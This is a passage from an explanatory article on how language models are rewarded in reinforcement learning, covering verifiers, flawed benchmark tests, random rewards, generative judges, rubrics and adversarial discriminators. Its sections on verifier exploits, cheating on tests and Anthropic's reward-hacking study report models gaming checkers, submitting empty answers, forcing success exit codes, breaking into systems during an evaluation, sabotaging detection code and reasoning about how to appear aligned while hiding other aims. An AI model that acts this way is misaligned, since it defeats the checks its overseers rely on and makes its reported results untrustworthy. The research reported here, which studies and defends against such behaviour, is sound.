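In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO at the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage relies on the value function's later forecasts. PPO did nearly as well as GRPO with $\lambda = 1$, where the value function serves only as a baseline.

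R1-Zero's GRPO training also let the policy move further from its starting point. The KL coefficient, which scales the penalty for diverging from a reference model, was only 0.001, and the latest policy became the new reference model every 400 steps. InstructGPT had kept the starting model as the reference throughout training.

### Value functions return

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can't single out the step that went wrong. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that more accurate value functions could fix this.

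Shan and colleagues first trained ordinary value functions, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict how often a fixed policy would go on to solve a problem. The larger ones were barely more accurate, and results at every size varied a lot between random seeds. They suspect that a single pass through the network doesn't allow enough computation. They cite a proof that some value functions are too complex to compute in one pass, but the ones needed for mathematics problems may not be among them.

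Their alternative, GenAC, uses a language model that reasons in writing about the partial solution, then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a stronger policy is more likely to finish the same partial solution correctly. If the critic predicts a 0.6 chance of success and the solution turns out to be correct, it receives a reward of $1 - (1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.84$.

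Training on real outcomes was important. The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5, which was given the same prompt but no training for the task.

Shan and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with several methods and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. GenAC averaged 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary pretrained value function and 50.2% for GRPO. Most of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks, and there was no gain on MATH-500. GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per step as standard PPO. Shan and colleagues say that faster learning offsets this, but a comparison at equal total computation would strengthen their case. The reward in all these runs still came from checking final answers.

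### Correct answers in the wrong form

A program that checks answers against a key can reject a correct answer because it is written differently. It may not recognize that "180 minutes" equals "3 hours," or that 0.5π can mean 90° in geometry. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three popular program checkers make this mistake, using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. Those labels closely matched human judgments on a sample of 1,000.

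When the checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected on average 14% of the correct answers from a strong reasoning model, and about 22% on one set of harder problems. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down. On general science questions, Math-Verify, a widely used checker, recognized only 47% of the correct answers. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also warns that Math-Verify can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with multiple answers.

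GRPO can turn one such error into a strong training signal. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, but the program rejects the one written as "180 minutes." With an accurate checker, all four advantages would be zero. Instead, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get 0.58, so the policy learns to avoid a correct way of writing the answer.

Errors would do less damage if they occurred at random. With 14% of correct answers rejected and 1% of incorrect ones accepted, the average reward would be 0.86 for a correct answer and 0.01 for an incorrect one, so training would still favor correct answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model errors as two such rates and test two ways of correcting for them in training. Both improved results, with artificial errors and with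 real ones. But real errors depend on how the policy writes its answers, so the rates can change as it learns.

### A learned verifier for the rejected answers

A language model can recognize equivalent answers that the rules miss. Huang and colleagues still checked every answer with the program first, then had a 1.5-billion-parameter language model review only those the program rejected. Unlike the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues, this model is given the reference answer and only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches it. A policy trained with the combination averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the program alone, but training took about 26% longer.

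Huang and colleagues then trained the small model specifically for verification. On a fixed set of the program's rejections, it now recognized 62% of the correct answers instead of 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But it was worse as a source of reward. After about 450 steps of training the policy, the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted despite its improved accuracy on ordinary answers.

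To see how common this weakness was, they tested a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer. The trained verifier accepted nearly empty answers such as "{" 29.5% of the time, and the untrained version accepted them 23.6% of the time. Yet the policy had never exploited the untrained version, much as the errors in McKinney and colleagues' reward models had not shown up with the original policies. Larger models usually accepted fewer fake answers, but a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model still accepted 18.9% of the nearly empty ones.

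xVerify, a trained verifier that gives its verdict without written reasoning, was almost immune. When Huang and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout. They recommend this kind of verifier, partly because fake answers can't lead its reasoning astray. It also had different training data, so the lack of written reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

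The case for risking a learned verifier is stronger when answers are hard to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong verifier matters most when the training data is hard to verify. If the answers are whole numbers, a program may be enough to check them.

### Flawed unit tests

The same problem is more complicated in code, because a program can be correct in ways its tests didn't anticipate. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in public software. Three experts reviewed each task before the set's release in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reexamined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

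About a third of the audited tasks had tests that required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that used a different name failed. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features the description never mentioned. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

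OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of it. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Passing a flawed test can be a sign of memorization. In one task, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, apparently recalled from the software's release notes.

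OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. It estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some have the opposite problem, with tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and OpenAI's AI agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

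These are benchmarks, but developers train on similar material. R1's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from public software projects, checked by unit tests. For some competition problems whose official tests were secret, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate tests. DeepSeek then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known wrong solutions. Tests chosen this way are good at catching mistakes people have already made, but a policy that samples millions of programs may make new ones that the tests miss.

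### Random rewards

The most awkward result for RLVR concerns rewards that carry no information at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correctness check with various bad substitutes, including a coin toss. This is how much accuracy on MATH-500 improved:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
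| Agreement with the majority of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. Without it, the updates would be expected to cancel out, because random rewards favor no answer on average. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipping limits for a token with probability 0.85 are 0.68 and 1.02. Since a probability can't exceed 1, only the lower limit can take effect. Clipping therefore restrains decreases in the token's probability more than increases, and the policy does more of what it already tends to do.

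This model often reasons by writing Python code, and it is more accurate when it does, even though it can't run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with uninformative rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this habit, generally gained little or nothing from the same rewards.

So a Qwen model's improvement after RLVR doesn't by itself show that the model learned from the correct answers. On this test, the 7.7-point difference between correct and random rewards is a better guide to what the answer key added than the full 29.1-point gain. Researchers need a random-reward control, just as best-of-n experiments need a random-selection control, and they need to test more than one family of models.

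Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen policies, as did Shan and colleagues. Their main comparisons start each method from the same model, so the differences between methods are still informative, but the total gains are harder to interpret. The random-reward result fits DeepSeek's own view that much of the ability was already present in the pretrained model, but it does not show that random rewards could have produced R1-Zero, which started from a different model and trained for far longer.

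### Cheating on the tests

A policy that only writes answers can exploit whatever a checker gets wrong. An agent that can run commands may also be able to interfere with the checker. In a coding task, for example, it can make the program exit with a success code before any test can fail. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

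In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when such cheating is rewarded. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing unit tests. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

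Ordinary RLHF afterward made the model behave well in chat-like tests but left much of the misbehavior in agentic tasks. Telling the model in the prompt during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that the model otherwise associates cheating with being misaligned in general, and that permission breaks the association.

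The researchers had taught the model about the cheats and picked tasks where the cheats would work, so these rates don't predict what happens in normal training. But the tasks were real, and the reward came from automated tests.

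## Critics that write out their reasoning before they score (2022–2026)

A program checker can't grade a proof written in ordinary prose or medical advice. A reward model can score both, but it produces only a number, computed in a single pass through the network. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment of the output and then gives a verdict or a score, which a program turns into the reward.

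A judge that writes out its reasoning can work through a calculation step by step instead of having to get the result in one pass. It also produces a different assessment with each sample, so one can average several, whereas a scalar reward model returns the same score for the same answer every time. Writing out the reasoning requires far more computation per score.

### Critiques written to help people

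The first critics of this kind wrote for human readers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model by maximum likelihood to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. Labelers then looked for flaws, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. They reported flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries when they had critiques, compared with 54% when they didn't.

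Longer lists of flaws could contain more false ones. To check for this, writers made some of the summaries deliberately misleading and recorded the flaw they had hidden in each. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra flaws were mostly real.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can describe every flaw it can detect. They chose the better of two summaries using either the model's probability that a summary contained a flaw or people's ratings of how severe the flaw in its written critique was. Choosing by probability gave better summaries, and the gap showed no sign of closing in larger models, although the written critiques did better on addition problems and reading comprehension. So a written critique can leave out information that a score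 would use, though some of that information may be a poor basis for judgment. For example, the researchers suggest that the model could recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler makes more mistakes.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained by RLHF to write critiques of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug and ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model fitted to these rankings was used to train CriticGPT, so the critic was itself trained with a scalar critic. Because the contractors knew of at least one real flaw in the altered code, they could tell whether a critique had found it. They agreed with each other less when ranking critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those rankings did much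 worse.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, although the human reviewers had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques included more of these as well as more real bugs. When people edited CriticGPT's drafts, the edited critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs and about as many real ones.

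The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless," most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who read the critique found a serious flaw in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The difference overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

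McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved labels because it was too expensive, though that would have been the real test. They warn that a critic might remove some human biases but add new, more consistent ones that a policy could learn to exploit.

### A written check and the probability of "Yes"

To use such a critic without a human reader, one has to get a number out of it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, asked the model whether the answer is correct and used its probability of "Yes" as the score. Their main version writes a check $z$ of the solution $y$ to problem $x$ before it answers, and the score is an average over $K = 32$ such checks:

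$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta\left(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, z_i\right), \qquad z_i \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)$$

In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus for $10 each, with 20% off for bundling those two. The solution used $10 as the price of both bundled services together, which made the bundle $8 and his savings $42. The correct savings are $34. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the bundle price as $16 and scored the solution 0.0015.

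Bai and colleagues had found that written reasoning pushes each verdict close to 0 or 1, and averaging also reduces this problem. A wrong solution to a harder algebra problem averaged 0.438, about the score it would get if 14 of the 32 checks had approved it. The scalar verifier gave the same solution 0.827.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model, wrote the checks used for training. It was given a reference solution with the correct answer, which made errors easier to point out. Zhang and colleagues kept only the checks with the right verdict. That filter alone would not have been enough, since a worthless check would still have the right yes-or-no verdict half the time by chance. The trained verifier never received a reference solution.

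When a 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among Gemini's solutions, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. But a scalar verifier also brings large gains, so it is fairer to compare the two kinds of verifier. On a set of college mathematics questions, a single attempt at each got 47.6% right. Choosing the best of 32 attempts raised that to 53.0% with a scalar verifier and 56.1% with one that wrote out its checks. A verifier that answered only "Yes" or "No" did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, so most of the extra gain came from writing out the checks.

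On MATH, the verifier with written checks needed only about five solutions per problem to match the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result. It used 32 checks per solution, or about 160 per problem, so it may not have reduced total computation. All these experiments used best-of-n, so they don't show how well the verifier would work as a reward, when a policy in training could learn to exploit its mistakes.

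### Scores for open-ended answers

General requests call for different criteria each time, so DeepSeek's judge for them, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own criteria. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had it list principles suited to the request, critique the candidate answers by those principles and give each answer a score from 1 to 10. They trained it with GRPO on ordinary preference data. For a set of several answers, the reward is +1 if the judge gives its highest score to the best one and −1 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on whether the critique itself is sound.

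Before that stage, the team trained the judge to maximize the likelihood of sampled judgments that reached the right verdict. When the sampling model couldn't reach the right verdict, the team included it in the prompt. The resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, particularly on reasoning tasks, presumably because a model that already has the verdict doesn't need to work it out.

Liu and colleagues combined several assessments by adding up their scores. Two good answers may both get a 7 in one assessment, but their totals after 32 assessments will rarely be equal. They also trained a scalar model to estimate which assessments were sound, and added up only the scores from the half it rated highest. The table compares the results with those of a scalar reward model built from the same 27-billion-parameter language model and trained on compatible data.

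| Judge | Reward Bench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 assessments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The judge that writes out its reasoning does better on average but worse on two of the four benchmarks, even after 32 assessments. One of those two, PPE Correctness, consists of tasks with checkable answers, where Zhang and colleagues had found that writing helped. The results may differ because their verifier had trained on worked checks of mathematics problems, and writing doesn't help a judge that hasn't learned to check the kind of work it is scoring.

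Removing the principles lowered the average score for a single assessment from 69.9 to 67.5. The choice of principles also matters. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was 76.1% accurate without principles and 75.9% accurate with principles it wrote itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct verdicts raised its accuracy to 77.8%. GPT-4o could not apply this filter unaided because it requires the correct answers, so the higher figure only indicates what good principles could achieve. Liu and colleagues left the use of their judge in reinforcement learning to future work.

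Critic-RM, a design from Meta, writes a critique but keeps the scalar output. As Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, describe it, the model writes a critique of one answer, and an added output layer then reads the answer and the critique and returns a continuous score. The critiques for training come from the same language model, so the method needs no stronger teacher:

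1. Sample several critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. Keep a pair of answers only if the average score of the one people preferred is higher.
3. Have the model summarize the critiques or rank them and keep the best.
4. Train on writing critiques first, then shift the weight toward predicting preferences in the last pass through the data.

The last step is a compromise, because critique writing benefits from several passes over varied examples, while reward models tend to overfit after one. Yu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and prompted judges. The filter in the second step removes some mislabeled pairs, but it also removes pairs that people judged correctly and the model got wrong, which are the pairs the model could learn the most from.

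### Rubrics

A rubric fixes the criteria for a task before anyone grades an answer, and the judge scores each criterion separately. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer. Each item has a title, a description and a weight. Essential items are facts or safety checks whose omission invalidates the answer. Important items cover reasoning and completeness, optional items cover style, and pitfall items describe common mistakes.

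Suppose a rubric for advice about a child's fever has three items: when to see a doctor (essential, weight 5), how often to give medicine (important, weight 3) and brevity (optional, weight 1). A brief answer that correctly says how often to give medicine but never mentions a doctor would score $4/9 \approx 0.44$ under a plain weighted average. If that omission is meant to invalidate the answer, the reward has to be zero. Otherwise, a policy can make up for a missing safety warning by satisfying easier items.

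The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training runs that go beyond mathematics. One run combined program-checked rewards on problems with definite answers and rubric rewards on open-ended questions, and the mixture did better than either reward alone. That supports using rubrics alongside program checkers, although a mixed run may also benefit from a wider range of questions. The survey also mentions rubrics for mathematics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

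Splitting a judgment into separate criteria makes each part easier, but a learned judge still has to decide whether the answer meets each one. The reward also covers only what the rubric's author thought to include.

### A verifier for proofs, and a second one for its criticisms

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is hard to check. Ten months later, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generative judge to check them. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed.

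The verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives one of these scores. Its reward, if the response has the right format, is

$$1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $s'$ the verifier's. For a proof with a true score of 0.5, the verifier earns 1 for answering 0.5 and 0.5 for answering either 0 or 1. But it can earn the full reward with an invented list of problems, as long as the number is right. DeepSeek-GRM's reward had the same gap.

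Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticisms. Mathematicians graded a sample of these criticisms on whether the problems existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. Because the meta-verifier's grades were also part of the reward, some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier grades highly.

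The verifier's score then served as a reward for training a proof generator. A generator asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response tended to declare the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. A model that judges its own writing may prefer its own style, but this result is only indirect evidence of that, because a model that misses a gap in its argument while writing is also likely to miss it while reading.

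The team's remedy was to pay the generator for grading itself accurately. With $R_Y$ as the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ as the reward for the self-assessment, the generator receives

$$0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

The second term is high only if the self-assigned score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the analysis sound. If the analyses are otherwise sound, the rewards are:

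| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator always receives a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for leaving it unreported, and the highest reward for fixing the flaw before it finishes. In tests on difficult competition problems, the trained generator scored its own proofs, and the final verifier judged the highest-scoring ones to be clearly better than the average.

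As the generator improved, it wrote proofs that the verifier often misjudged, so the verifier needed new training labels. The team produced these automatically by running many analyses of each proof. If one analysis catches a subtle flaw 10% of the time, at least one of 32 independent analyses will catch it with probability $1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$. The meta-verifier then checked whether the reported flaws were real. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. This procedure replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and the team says that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. However, a flawed proof still gets a 1 if every analysis misses its flaws.

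For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results are much stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores. They show that a policy can train against a verifier that writes out its reasoning without merely learning to exploit its errors. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the meta-verifier and how much from the large search.

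### Critics that improve answers but misjudge them

Another way to train a critic is to reward it when its feedback improves the generator's output. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critic comments on a program, the generator revises it, and the critic's reward depends on whether the revised program passes its tests. This method needs no human critiques and gives the critic little reward for vague comments.

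It also gives credit to critics that are bad at judging. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and a critic calls every one of them wrong. If the generator then repairs 20 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 6 of the 60 correct ones, 74 answers are correct after revision. The critic has raised accuracy by 14 percentage points, although it misjudged 60 of the 100 answers and would be useless as a source of reward for training a policy.

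*Critique-RL* (2025) treats discriminability and helpfulness as separate skills and trains them in order. In the first stage, the critic judges each step and the final answer, and is rewarded directly for correct judgments. The second stage rewards feedback that leads to better revisions while preserving the first skill. This is meant to avoid critics that object to everything or to nothing. Because the first stage rewards correct judgments, the method needs training tasks whose answers can be checked reliably.

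### Empty answers that judges accept

Many judges in RLVR, like the verifier that Huang and colleagues trained, have an easier task because their prompt includes the correct answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains such a judge for a range of subjects and uses the judge's confidence in its verdict as the reward.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, learned how badly this can fail after one training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently marked correct. The researchers then tested ten responses that contained no answer on a range of judges. For three of these responses, the table gives the percentage of questions on a mixed-subject test for which each judge accepted the response.

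| Judge | ":" | "Thought process:" | "Solution" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 28.9 | 22.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest judges. The larger Qwen model was fooled several times as often as the smaller one, so greater capability did not reliably protect these models. Neither did special training, since a dedicated verifier accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems.

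Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict and taking a majority vote over several verdicts are both common remedies, but neither worked reliably, and they sometimes made matters worse. As with ensembles of reward models, voting can't remove an error that most of the votes share. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, helped substantially.

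The most effective fix was additional training data. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, then kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it incorrect. They added these fragments to 160,000 existing examples and trained two judges, called Master-RMs, to give a bare yes or no. The judges almost never accepted the ten empty responses, which were not in the added data, and the smaller judge agreed with human verdicts as closely as before. The larger one still accepted a lone comma on 5.1% of questions in one general reasoning test.

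Huang and colleagues had also found that a verifier trained to give its verdict without written reasoning was the hardest to fool. Written reasoning makes a judge better at finding errors in serious attempts, but the judge may still miss that an answer contains no attempt at all. Resisting ten fixed phrases in a test is also much easier than holding up through a long training run. Zhao and colleagues note that their added data did not cover phrases at the end of an answer, such as those that announce a final check.

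## Discriminators trained alongside language models again (2023–2026)

Human-written examples have qualities that rubrics tend to leave out, such as the small size of a typical bug fix or the range of tones in a collection of stories. A discriminator can learn these qualities from the examples alone. This makes adversarial training attractive again for tasks where good examples exist but no program can check everything that matters.

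Language models are also better suited to adversarial training than they were in 2016, because a pretrained model can now serve as either generator or discriminator. The generator still chooses discrete words, so most of the new methods use the discriminator's score as a reward, as GAIL did.

### Early attempts

In *Fine-tuning Language Models with Generative Adversarial Reward Modelling*, Zhang, Lau and colleagues (2023) proposed adversarial feedback as an alternative to both human comparisons and supervised tuning. In their method, RLGAF, the language model never trains on the expert demonstrations directly and learns about them only through adversarial training. They reported results competitive with RLHF and supervised tuning but called them preliminary.

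*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) uses no separate discriminator. The language model answers prompts from its supervised dataset, and its next version learns to prefer the dataset's answers to the previous version's. The loss resembles DPO's, but the dataset's answer is always the preferred one, like the real picture in Jolicoeur-Martineau's relativistic GAN. The first round, with 50,000 of the model's own answers, did about as well as DPO with 62,000 new examples. The second round did better than DPO on most test datasets.

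Once the model's answers match the dataset's, comparing them provides no more information, so self-play can't improve a model beyond its demonstrations, though a reward for correct results can.

### VARL

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use both kinds of information. Their method, verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), gives output $y$ for prompt $x$ the reward

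$$R(x,y) = v(x,y)\; D(\phi(y), x)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the output passes a check and 0 if it fails. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that the output came from the demonstrations, which are usually human-written. The feature map $\phi$ selects or summarizes the part of the output that the discriminator reads.

Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of outputs for each prompt, and the checker tests them.
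2. The discriminator scores the outputs that passed.
3. GRPO updates the policy with the product of the two results.
4. The discriminator trains to tell demonstrations from the policy's passing outputs.

Suppose one of four attempted bug fixes fails and the others pass with discriminator scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The rewards are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.375. VARL's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.375, −0.175, 0.125 and 0.425. Training therefore discourages the least human-looking of the three working fixes, though less than it discourages the broken one.

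### Controlling what the discriminator learns

A discriminator can use any difference between human and generated text, including trivial ones. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung widely during training, and the policy received less reward from the check on story quality.

They fixed this with the feature map. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, summarizes each story's plot, style, tone and other qualities, and the discriminator reads only the summary. For bug fixing, the feature map only removes the reasoning that the policy writes before its code. The human examples contain no such reasoning, so the discriminator could otherwise use it to identify the policy's outputs immediately. Whoever designs the feature map still decides which human qualities the policy can learn, but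 doesn't have to specify what those qualities should look like.

The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the check. Its scores have no effect on outputs that fail, and training on them might teach it to recognize obvious failures instead of differences between human and generated solutions.

Like AIRL, VARL trains its discriminator on older outputs as well as new ones, so that the discriminator can still detect earlier faults. It keeps two replay buffers, one with the most recent passing outputs and the other with a random sample of all passing outputs so far. Each supplies half of the discriminator's generated examples.

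VARL also guards against the overly accurate discriminators that Arjovsky and Bottou analyzed. It trains only the discriminator for the first 20 steps, then updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the policy's latest outputs is below 80%.

### Why the reward uses a plain probability

GAIL used $-\log(1-D)$ as its reward, and Finn and colleagues used the discriminator's logit. Damani and colleagues chose $D$ itself because they multiply the discriminator's reward by a pass-or-fail result, which changes which functions work.

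Let $\alpha$ be the policy's pass rate, $q$ the distribution of features among its passing outputs, and $p$ their distribution among the demonstrations. With an optimal discriminator, the average reward is

$$\alpha \sum_z \frac{p(z)\,q(z)}{p(z)+q(z)} = \alpha\left[\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_z \frac{(p(z)-q(z))^2}{p(z)+q(z)}\right]$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the distributions match and 2 when they don't overlap. The policy can therefore raise its reward by passing more often or by matching the demonstrations more closely.

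If the second factor were the logit, the average reward would be $-\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is never positive. In the three-output example from the GAN section, the KL divergence is 0.085. The average reward would be −0.043 for a policy with a 50% pass rate and −0.085 for one with a 100% pass rate, so getting more answers right would lower the reward. With the plain probability, the average rises from 0.239 to 0.478.

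The probability also lies between 0 and 1, so no single output can get a very large reward and cause a very large update. If the policy matched the demonstrations exactly, every passing output would get 0.5, and only correctness would affect training.

### Bug fixes and stories

For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human fix and unit tests. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with VARL raised its accuracy on 500 test problems from 50% to 65%. RLVR, which used the unit tests alone, reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as human ones.

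One of the faulty programs used the wrong symbol for powers and stored the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning fixed only the first mistake. The RLVR model replaced the program with a different algorithm, which was also wrong. The VARL model fixed both mistakes and left the rest of the program unchanged.

With the discriminator as the only reward, edits stayed small but accuracy didn't improve, so the gain in accuracy depended on the unit tests. The discriminator's training data included failed fixes, so it could in principle have learned that human fixes work and many generated ones don't. It evidently learned easier clues, since a small edit is visible in the code while correctness has to be worked out.

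This may not hold for every task. Damani and colleagues say that another adversarial method, RARO, performs strongly on reasoning without a task-specific verifier. They also mention GAD, which uses a discriminator to train a language model to imitate a proprietary one without access to the proprietary model's token probabilities.

The story experiment had no program checker. During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each generated story with a human-written one from Reddit, and the generated story passed if the judge preferred it. For the final evaluation, Damani and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, with a different prompt. VARL raised the win rate of a model based on Llama 3.1 8B against human stories from 2% to 22%.

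RLVR's win rate was slightly higher, but its stories were much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's mix of stories was much closer to the human one. GPT-5.5 also supplied these labels, and some of them, such as tone, describe qualities the discriminator's summaries had covered. This shows that the policy learned to match the intended features, but human readers might notice other differences.

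### A test that the model could edit

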